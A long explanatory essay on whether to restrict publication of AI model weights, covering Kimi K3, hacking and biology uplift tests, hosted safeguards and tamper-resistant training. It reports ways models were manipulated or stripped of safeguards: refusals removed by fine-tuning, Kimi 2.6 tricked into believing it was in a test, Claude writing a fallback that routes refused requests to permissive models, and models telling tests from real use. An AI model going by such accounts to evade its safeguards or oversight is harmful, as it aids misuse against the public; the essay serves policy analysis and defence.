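# Restricting the release of AI model weights: the case for, the case against, and the problem of enforcement

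## Model weights and the ways of limiting who has them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers store them in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model, change it and pass it on. Some developers keep the file secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others put it online for anyone to download. Since about 2019 researchers and companies, and later governments, have argued over whether the law should limit who may publish or hold the weights of the most capable models. Two events in 2026 intensified the argument. A US order took two models offline worldwide, which was possible because customers could reach them only through a service. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model close to the best that American companies were selling. No order can take Kimi K3 offline in the same way, because other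 people have copies on their own machines.

### What the numbers do

A very small model might estimate the price of a house by multiplying its floor area by one number and adding another. Finding two good numbers requires collecting data on a few thousand sales and adjusting the numbers until the estimates fit the sale prices. The two numbers can then be written on a slip of paper, and anyone who copies them can estimate house prices without the sales data.

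A large language model works the same way, but with billions or trillions of numbers. A training program feeds it text, compares its prediction of the next token (a short word or a piece of one) with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Developers then add rounds of post-training to teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests, and the results of both stages are stored in the same file.

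Producing a model's weights takes far more computing than using them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion weights, took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. A single chip would have needed about 240 years. The finished model runs on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Most of the policy argument follows from that gap, since the expensive part happens once and copying the weights costs next to nothing.

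Besides the weights file, a user needs the code that tells a computer how to combine the numbers in it, and OpenAI warns that its gpt-oss models reach their best performance only with the chat format used in their training. Developers who want people to use their models publish the code and format too. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), recent gains in ability come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers. The gain from longer computing depends partly on how much computing the holder of the file can afford.

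One project also produces several sets of weights. The glossary in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, counts pre-trained weights, checkpoints saved partway through training, and the weights of fine-tuned versions as "weights". Anyone drafting a law on a model's weights has to say which of these it covers.

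### How big the file is

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, with 8 bits to the byte, that makes

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The actual download is somewhat larger. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts it at 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish models. Most of the difference comes from the format of the weights, which Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists as MXFP4. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so MXFP4 adds a shared scaling factor for every block of 32 weights. This raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to 1.49 terabytes. The remaining 70 gigabytes or so are probably parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision. OpenAI did the same with gpt-oss-120b, and both models' files average about 4.5 bits per weight.

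Kimi K3, one of the most capable models in the world, fits on a portable drive and downloads in three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. Far fewer people can afford to run it well than to store it. It uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token, but the selection changes from token to token, so a fast service needs all of them in memory. Twenty 80-gigabyte chips would barely hold them, and Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026).

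### Open, closed and hosted

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, which is less than "open source" traditionally means. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so users can modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Open-weight models can also come with conditions. Under the Kimi K3 licence, a business that sells access to models and takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Willison gives the company credit for never calling this open source.

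A closed-weight model is one whose weights the developer keeps private. A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, and users send it requests over a network. A hosted model can also be open-weight, as Kimi K3 became, although people often treat "hosted" and "closed" as synonyms. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 as a hosted service only. Within three days the company stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, and Willison found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models.

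In practice, closed and open-weight models differ in who can intervene once people are using them. The host of a closed model can filter requests, watch for misuse, ban accounts and withdraw the model. Each host of an open-weight model can do the same for its own customers, but a user who dislikes the filters can download the weights and run the model without a host. This also benefits organizations such as banks and clinics, which can run the model on their own machines and send no data to anyone.

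*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a spectrum of access that runs from internal company use, through hosted access and conditionally gated releases, to unrestricted download. It identifies the public release of the weights as the critical point. The developer can no longer update filters, revoke access or shut the model down after that.

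In a gated download, people must apply or accept terms before they get the file. How much this limits access depends on who checks the applications. If anyone can click through the form, the weights are effectively public, and the developer gains only a list of contact details.

Copies for vetted partners don't fit neatly on Zhang's spectrum, because a developer can lose some control over a model well before the public gets access to its weights. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI agreed to deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at three nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) later announced that Venado, by then on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3. The weights of o3 are closed to the public, but on Venado the model runs on government chips, where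 OpenAI presumably sees much less than it does on its own service.

### How people turn one model into another

Anyone who has a model's weights can alter them to make derivatives of the model. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a small amount of new data, such as medical notes or text in a neglected language. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which shrinks the file and reduces the hardware needed to run the model. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. NTIA notes that quantization and merging require no new data, and that customizing a model typically takes far less skill and computing power than training one from scratch.

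Unlike the other techniques, distillation does not require the original model's weights. It trains one model on the outputs of another, so someone who can query a closed model through a service can reproduce some of its abilities.

### Publishing, transferring, holding, using

People who call for "restrictions on open weights" can have different laws in mind. NTIA lists prohibitions on wide distribution, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, limits on access to hosted services, and compulsory staged release, in which access widens gradually. It helps to sort these proposals by the act they restrict.

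A rule on *publishing* forbids the developer and everyone else from putting weights where anyone can get them. A rule on *transferring* governs handing weights to a particular party, as export controls do. A rule on *holding* makes it unlawful to have a copy, either at all or without a licence. A rule on *using* governs running the model or selling access to it. The first three are distribution limits. A rule on use is different because someone with a copy may never run it, and customers of a hosted service run the model without having a copy.

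These rules differ greatly in how hard they are to enforce. Few organisations can train a frontier model (one that matches the most capable of its time), so regulators enforcing a ban on publishing would have few developers to watch, whereas a ban on holding weights would apply to everyone with a disk drive. Private licences already restrict use, but with little apparent effect. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

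Four awkward cases show how much depends on the choice.

A developer that gives its model weights to fifty vetted hospitals, so that patient records never leave the premises, has not published them. A ban on publication would not cover this sharing, but a rule on transfers would apply to each of the fifty copies. In a 2024 Federal Register notice, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA asked how many recipients would make weights "widely available" and offered 10,000 or a million as possible cut-offs. Fifty is far below both. Yet if each hospital independently had a one per cent chance of losing the file in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 40 per cent. The number of recipients is therefore a poor measure of whether the weights will stay with those recipients. A law that allows such transfers would do better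 to set conditions on holding the weights, such as secure storage and a ban on passing copies along.

If someone steals the weights of a closed model and posts them, the thief breaks a ban on publishing but the developer does not. Meta's LLaMA leaked in a similar way in 2023, after a limited release to researchers. People who then download the file break no law unless the law also restricts holding the weights. NTIA's Federal Register notice defines its subject as models whose weights "have been released openly to the public", which fits stolen weights poorly because the developer never released them. It makes more sense to call a model open-weight as soon as anyone can download it, since what people can do with a file doesn't depend on how it got out. The notice also asked whether anyone can regain control of weights that have already spread, at what cost and how reliably. NTIA's later report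 said that platforms can delete the file, but users who have it can share it by other means.

**Weights published abroad.** Suppose an engineer in Ohio downloads Kimi K3. An American ban on publishing weights would be hard to apply to Moonshot, the developer in Beijing. It might apply to Hugging Face, which is headquartered in New York, but not to the engineer, who has only received a file. Only a rule on possessing or importing weights would cover the download. If the engineer's employer instead buys Kimi K3 by the token from a hosting company, it holds no weights, and only a rule on use would affect it. NTIA conceded that if other capable countries do not restrict publication, the risks persist whatever the United States does.

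If a laboratory publishes its training data, code and settings but keeps the weights, no rule on weights applies, and someone with enough chips could still produce a similar model. Training one the size of gpt-oss-120b would take 2.1 million chip-hours, or about $4.2 million at two dollars an hour, assuming the first run succeeds. A mid-sized company could do this, but a hobbyist couldn't. To prevent this, a government would have to restrict the publication of research, which is a much larger step than restricting a file. A limit on weights alone also becomes less effective as chips get cheaper.

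### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a small version, citing the risk of misuse. It then released larger versions, and in November the full model. GPT-2 remains the standard example of staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps so that problems can be noticed before more people have the model.

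In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report in July 2024, after receiving 332 comments. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting later models. The agency admitted that its report offered little insight into future releases.

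In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that Özcan and colleagues describe as comparable to a closed model OpenAI announced around the same time. In August 2025 OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before releasing them, it fine-tuned the larger one to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. Moonshot reported that its overall performance trailed two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

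## The argument for limits: dangerous abilities that cannot be recalled

The case for restricting weights begins with the worry that a dangerous model could end up on thousands of private machines, where nobody could take it back. The argument from that worry to a law depends on six premises.

1. Some models can materially help people cause mass harm.
2. A developer that hosts such a model can hold that risk down.
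3. Publishing the weights ends the host's control, and people who have the weights can remove the safeguards inside them.
4. Nobody can undo a release.
5. The added harm outweighs what wide release gives.
6. A legal limit would keep the weights from those who would misuse them, at an acceptable cost.

A reader can accept the first four premises and still oppose a law, because the danger might be small compared with the benefits, or the law might not work. This section examines premises 1, 2 and 4. Later sections examine the rest, starting with how easily people can remove the refusals that developers train into a model.

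### Help with hacking

On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a joint test of the model's hacking ability.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran two tests. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The early steps include crashing the program, and the last is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker's own code runs on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 did not reach code execution on any of the 41 tasks, so its score must have come from the earlier steps. The most capable models reached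 code execution on an average of 20 tasks.

The other test requires a complete attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four subnets. The attack path has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model before Kimi K3, reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole path in one of ten attempts.

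One success in ten is too little evidence to establish the true rate, which could be below 1 per cent or above 40. But if the rate is about 10 per cent, an attacker who tries twenty similar networks has an 88 per cent chance of getting all the way through at least one. A full-length run on GLM-5.2 costs about $46, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Kimi K3 is bigger and may cost more, though probably not enough to put off a criminal.

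Real networks would usually be harder to attack, because the simulation had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route to the target. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

To measure the American models' full ability, the testers switched off external safeguards that are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A criminal in July could therefore get help from Kimi K3 with attacks that the stronger American models might refuse to assist.

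Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, a column written a week after Kimi K3's launch, said that Chinese open models did not yet look capable of much damage but could be in future. In October, within months of the column, the security company Irregular reported testing GLM-5.3, a newer model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular also tested whether the model could find flaws planted in open-source code. Code memorised in training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that the researchers examined, so some of the model's apparent skill at finding flaws may be memory.

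In November the testing company Vals compared models on two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarises a WIRED story, reports that a downloadable DeepSeek model met 73 per cent of the objectives, while an OpenAI model available only to approved customers met 81 per cent. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, breaking into one company to reach another, where DeepSeek's model met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's met 27. An attempt with DeepSeek's model cost two or three dollars.

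The evidence also includes real attacks in which criminals used AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how people misused the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. Except in one distillation case, the misusers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are weaker than Anthropic's best. Open-weight models have reached part of that capability range. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks.

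Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, said in June that many of the AI-written exploits and malware that researchers had seen in real use weren't very good. But he also said hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to bypass GLM-5.2's restrictions.

Models clearly help with serious crime. The argument that they could cause mass harm relies either on the combined damage from a great many separate break-ins, which seems reasonable for the open-weight models of late 2026, or on a forecast that models will soon be able to break into well-defended targets such as power grids.

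### Help with biological weapons

A biological attack could kill far more people than a hack, but the evidence that models would help someone carry one out is weaker.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, were given the use of a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) turned off.

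Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2 per cent) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The more detailed measures suggest some benefit. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69 per cent of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimate that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the uncertainty range includes no effect. The models often supplied wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and both groups named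 YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The results are very different for work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices spent up to 13 hours on biosecurity-related problems. Those with access to several models did much better than those with only the internet, and they beat the expert baseline on several benchmarks.

The two studies are compatible if models provide knowledge and planning but cannot replace hands-on laboratory practice. People who already have a laboratory and some training would then gain the most, rather than complete beginners. Developers' ratings fit this reading. According to *BioTIER* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons, but it falls below Anthropic's threshold for helping experts develop new ones. OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 as "High" in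 biological and chemical capability.

Such ratings are partly precautionary. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. That result falls well short of showing that the models do provide such help.

Most of this research concerns closed models. CAISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but that finding doesn't measure how useful its answers are. An attacker would also need expertise, a laboratory, synthetic DNA and a way past order screening. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) leaves open whether an openly released model adds anything to what such a person could get from published sequences and search tools.

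It is reasonable to fear that the first premise holds for biology, but laboratory results don't yet confirm it. Those results aren't very reassuring either, because the one large trial used models that were more than a year out of date by late 2026.

### What a host can do about it

Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) and UK AISI list similar powers for a developer that hosts its own model. The developer can filter requests, ban accounts, withdraw the model, investigate suspicious users, and warn other companies or the authorities. When somebody finds a way around the safeguards, the developer can patch them for every user at once. It can also slow down heavy users, or reserve the most dangerous abilities for customers it has vetted, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best hacking models.

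CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the security company Mindgard convinced Kimi 2.6, one of Moonshot's earlier models, that it was running in a test environment. Over a week, Mindgard got it to produce bomb-making instructions and recipes for nerve agents, though a fluent recipe does not necessarily work. Mindgard reported the problem to Moonshot and heard nothing back. Moonshot could still patch its own service, but it cannot patch the copies that other people have downloaded.

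Hosting lowers the risk only if the host makes an effort to use these powers. Kimi K3 was still available only as a hosted model when the British and American governments published their test, and its safeguards had not prevented it from attempting the attacks.

### Misuse under a host's eye

People also misuse hosted models, including those of companies that try to prevent it. Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support developing biological weapons.

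The first came to light in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. The work was planned for a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used a "zero data retention" service, in which the provider does not keep customers' conversations.

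Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and with governments. The operator returned within days. The platform's developers also built a fallback that sent requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the fallback's code because the developers had described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

In another case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block that kind of work, so the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged that they gave limited, mostly clerical help. A third account was a relay that resold access to more than a dozen customers. One of them used the far more capable Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour.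 The classifiers did not block it because the proposal focused on weakening the virus.

The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and the classifiers barely intervened. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential, and these scientists were working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic still closed the accounts, saying the users were in countries it does not serve.

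Anthropic does not say that any of these scientists meant harm or that an attack was close. It withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents, which protects the researchers but also prevents outsiders from judging the cases for themselves. Anthropic also sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that hosting matters.

Still, Anthropic found these cases because it hosts its models, which is a good reply to anyone who cites them against hosting. CBS News also makes this point. If the same people had run an equally capable open-weight model on their own machines, no outside classifier would have blocked the chikungunya request or moved the bird flu researcher to weaker models, and Anthropic would have had no accounts to investigate.

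The cases support a modest version of the second premise. Anthropic detected the work and made some of it harder, but prevented little of it. Bans were especially ineffective against organised users. Anthropic also accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, and says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

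Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted, and that it must retain some data to spot misuse. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, went further in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) and called for limiting such tools to trusted researchers. Under either approach, legitimate users lose some privacy or convenience. A hospital may want no outside company to keep its data, but the same arrangement hid the chikungunya platform's conversations.

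A careful host also has no control over what its users do elsewhere. The chikungunya platform sent its refused requests to other companies' models. Separately, Anthropic found a researcher with links to Chinese military institutions building software to select air-defence targets. The researcher was also running a self-hosted model on an internal network, which Anthropic could discover only because the same project used Claude. As the models that people can run themselves improve, one host's refusals will prevent less misuse. That is a reason to keep strong weights private, though it is unclear how much this protects once comparable weights are public.

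### Why nobody can undo a release

For models with dangerous abilities, UK AISI describes the result of publishing the weights as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

A takedown still makes a model harder to get. If Hugging Face deletes the model's page, links in tutorials stop working and programs that download the file automatically fail. Someone who was merely curious will probably give up. But a determined newcomer only needs to find one person who still has the file and is willing to share it.

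Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded a model and the developer asks them all to delete it. Even if each of them is 99 per cent likely to comply, about ten copies will survive on average. If they decide independently, the chance that no copy survives is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000.

A single surviving copy is enough to restart the spread. Toh and Jain point out that people also repeatedly modify models and upload the results, which makes the models' origin harder to trace. Deleting the original page does not remove those versions.

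Mistakes in releasing weights are harder to correct because the weights cannot be recalled. This is not always harmful. OpenAI can no more recall GPT-2 than Moonshot can recall Kimi K3, but nobody now has any reason to want GPT-2 back. Mistakes are likely, however, because tests before release can miss dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. UK AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them. Users have years to try, with further training and better tools. If a host discovers after three months that its model can do something dangerous, it can add a filter, whereas a developer that has published the weights can do little except warn people.

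Holding weights back, by contrast, is easy to reverse, because the developer can publish them later. In August 2026, Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When Irregular tested the official release, the model refused none of its 13 attack scenarios. The delay may have given defenders some time to prepare, but whatever Z.ai changed did not make the model refuse those attacks.

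Delay also has drawbacks. Researchers and businesses go without the model in the meantime, and the evidence may still be unclear at the end. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Irreversibility also matters more when the world is slow to adapt. A software company can often fix a known flaw in days, which makes a released model's ability to exploit it less useful. Protecting a population against a new virus takes far longer, so an irreversible mistake would probably do more harm in biology than in hacking.

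### Amodei's position: the worry without the ban

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares much of this worry but rejects a ban on open-weight models. He set out his position on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. At the time, US officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia but not Anthropic, had signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model.

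In the statement, which Anthropic published, Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or severe repression. He thinks this danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to an army and a security ministry.

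Amodei's secondary fear is closer to the argument for limits. He worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning they may act against their developers' intentions. He says open-weight models potentially carry more of these risks than closed ones, whatever country they come from. It is very difficult to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

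He nevertheless thinks that banning American businesses from using these models would not reduce that risk, because the people who want to carry out attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledges that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says that has never been his goal.

Amodei proposes three other measures. He says the United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. It should also act against industrial-scale distillation. Finally, all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to go through safety testing before release. He thinks this testing would work only if it were global and included China.

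He agrees with the companies' letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. But he disputes its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, and wants rigorous testing to find out which is true.

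Amodei therefore accepts the fourth premise and would rely on tests to show whether open models add risk. His objection to the proposed ban concerns a rule on *using* weights, which would mostly bind people who obey the law. It has less force against a rule on *publishing* them, which would apply to the developer before any attacker had the file. He also opposes banning open-weight models as a category, but the testing he supports could still lead to a ban on publishing a particular model if the law forbids developers to publish models that fail their tests.

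## Can safeguards be built into the weights themselves?

Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over how people use it, almost by definition. The rest of the third premise, that people who have the weights can remove the safeguards inside them, is an engineering claim and could stop being true. If developers could publish models whose dangerous abilities no one could restore, nobody would need to recall those models, and much of the case for limits would no longer hold.

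### Why filters vanish and refusals give way

A host checks requests and answers with filters, which are separate programs and not part of the weights. A developer can publish its filters alongside the model, but anyone running the model can trivially disable them (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

Trained refusals are stored in the weights, so every copy of the model includes them. But developers add them after the model has learned most of what it knows, and they mainly change how it responds to requests. The knowledge remains, and a little further training can make it accessible again. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TamperBench* that even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to help with harmful requests, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own notes could weaken the refusals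 without noticing.

In May 2026 the Financial Times and the safety company Alice tested models that people had altered in this way. The journalists removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes with free software and no specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' reprint of the report, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to answer. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about releasing toxic gas indoors, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

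The software's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. That is an average of about 3,700 downloads per model, so most people who have one probably never removed a safeguard themselves.

Google replied that all open models have this problem and that it tests its own before release. The reply has some merit, because the tests of the altered models showed that they would answer but didn't show that the answers would help anyone do harm. A model with no dangerous abilities is also not much more dangerous without its refusals, but refusals are weak protection for a model that has dangerous abilities.

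### Making refusals harder to remove

Since at least 2023, researchers have tried to train models to resist this kind of tampering. One common approach is to simulate the attack during training. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how much its safeguards weaken, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would be less effective. The developer repeats this many times.

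Inventors of such defences often report that their methods survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Casper and colleagues found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them.

Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, trying many settings for each. They scored the results from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly the model complied with harmful requests. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a clumsy attack can severely damage a model's abilities. In one case, pushing for the most harmful answers possible cut a model's accuracy on the general test from 59 to 18 per cent, leaving it unlikely to be of much use to a criminal.

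Even with the condition, at least one attack pushed every model above 0.74, including five models with special defences. One of these defences, an early rehearsal method called TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But the TAR model scored only about 18 per cent on the general test before any attack, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended model. Part of the gap came from ignoring the requested answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

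The team itself also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full-strength attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a weakened attack. One defence, after tuning, cut the harmfulness score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Defences like this might stop a careless user, but an attacker with the weights can choose how hard to attack.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

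A more promising idea is to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology.

The researchers began with about 24,000 documents related to biological threats and had a language model extract a list of key terms. A program then flagged any training document that contained enough of those terms. More than 90 per cent of documents were not flagged and stayed in the training data without further review. In the lighter version of the filter, a small classifier read the flagged documents in part of the data and removed only those that looked hazardous. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

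The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data. They tested the models on questions about the biology behind such threats, chosen so that the answers were not dangerous. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered data did about as well as chance. They did not do measurably worse on unrelated subjects.

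The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with defences added after initial training.

However carefully the training data is filtered, a model can still use harmful information supplied in its prompt. When the researchers gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it and did well. Adding a technique that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material blocked this. But none of the defences stopped an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

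It is unclear how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, and the same may be true of models. Nobody has tested this properly with large models. The worry seems stronger for current models that work as agents, which can find and combine hundreds of papers, than for a model answering a question about one abstract.

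Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, raised a different objection in the Financial Times report. A model that has never seen dangerous material might be "naive" and fail to detect when someone is using it for harm. Rathi and Radford (2026) offer a partial answer in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual medical tokens, rather than whole documents, from the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing the computing only about thirtyfold.

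Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse medical questions. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models also struggled to tell one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could probably teach such a model to avoid a whole subject, but not to draw fine distinctions within it. This matters less for open weights, since people can remove the refusals.

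O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as abusiveness. Filtering can also fail because it is done poorly. OpenAI filtered the training data of its gpt-oss models, but Casper and colleagues report that the researchers who fine-tuned the models to test the worst case found the filtering ineffective.

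Filtering the training data is already the usual safeguard for models that work on genetic and protein sequences instead of text. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. But public databases hold large numbers of viral sequences, so someone who wanted to put the missing material back could easily find it.

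### Suppressing a subject during training

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression, again using medicine as the stand-in. The researchers removed the documents with the most medical content and trained the model normally on the rest. After every 50 steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed text, making the model slightly worse at predicting it.

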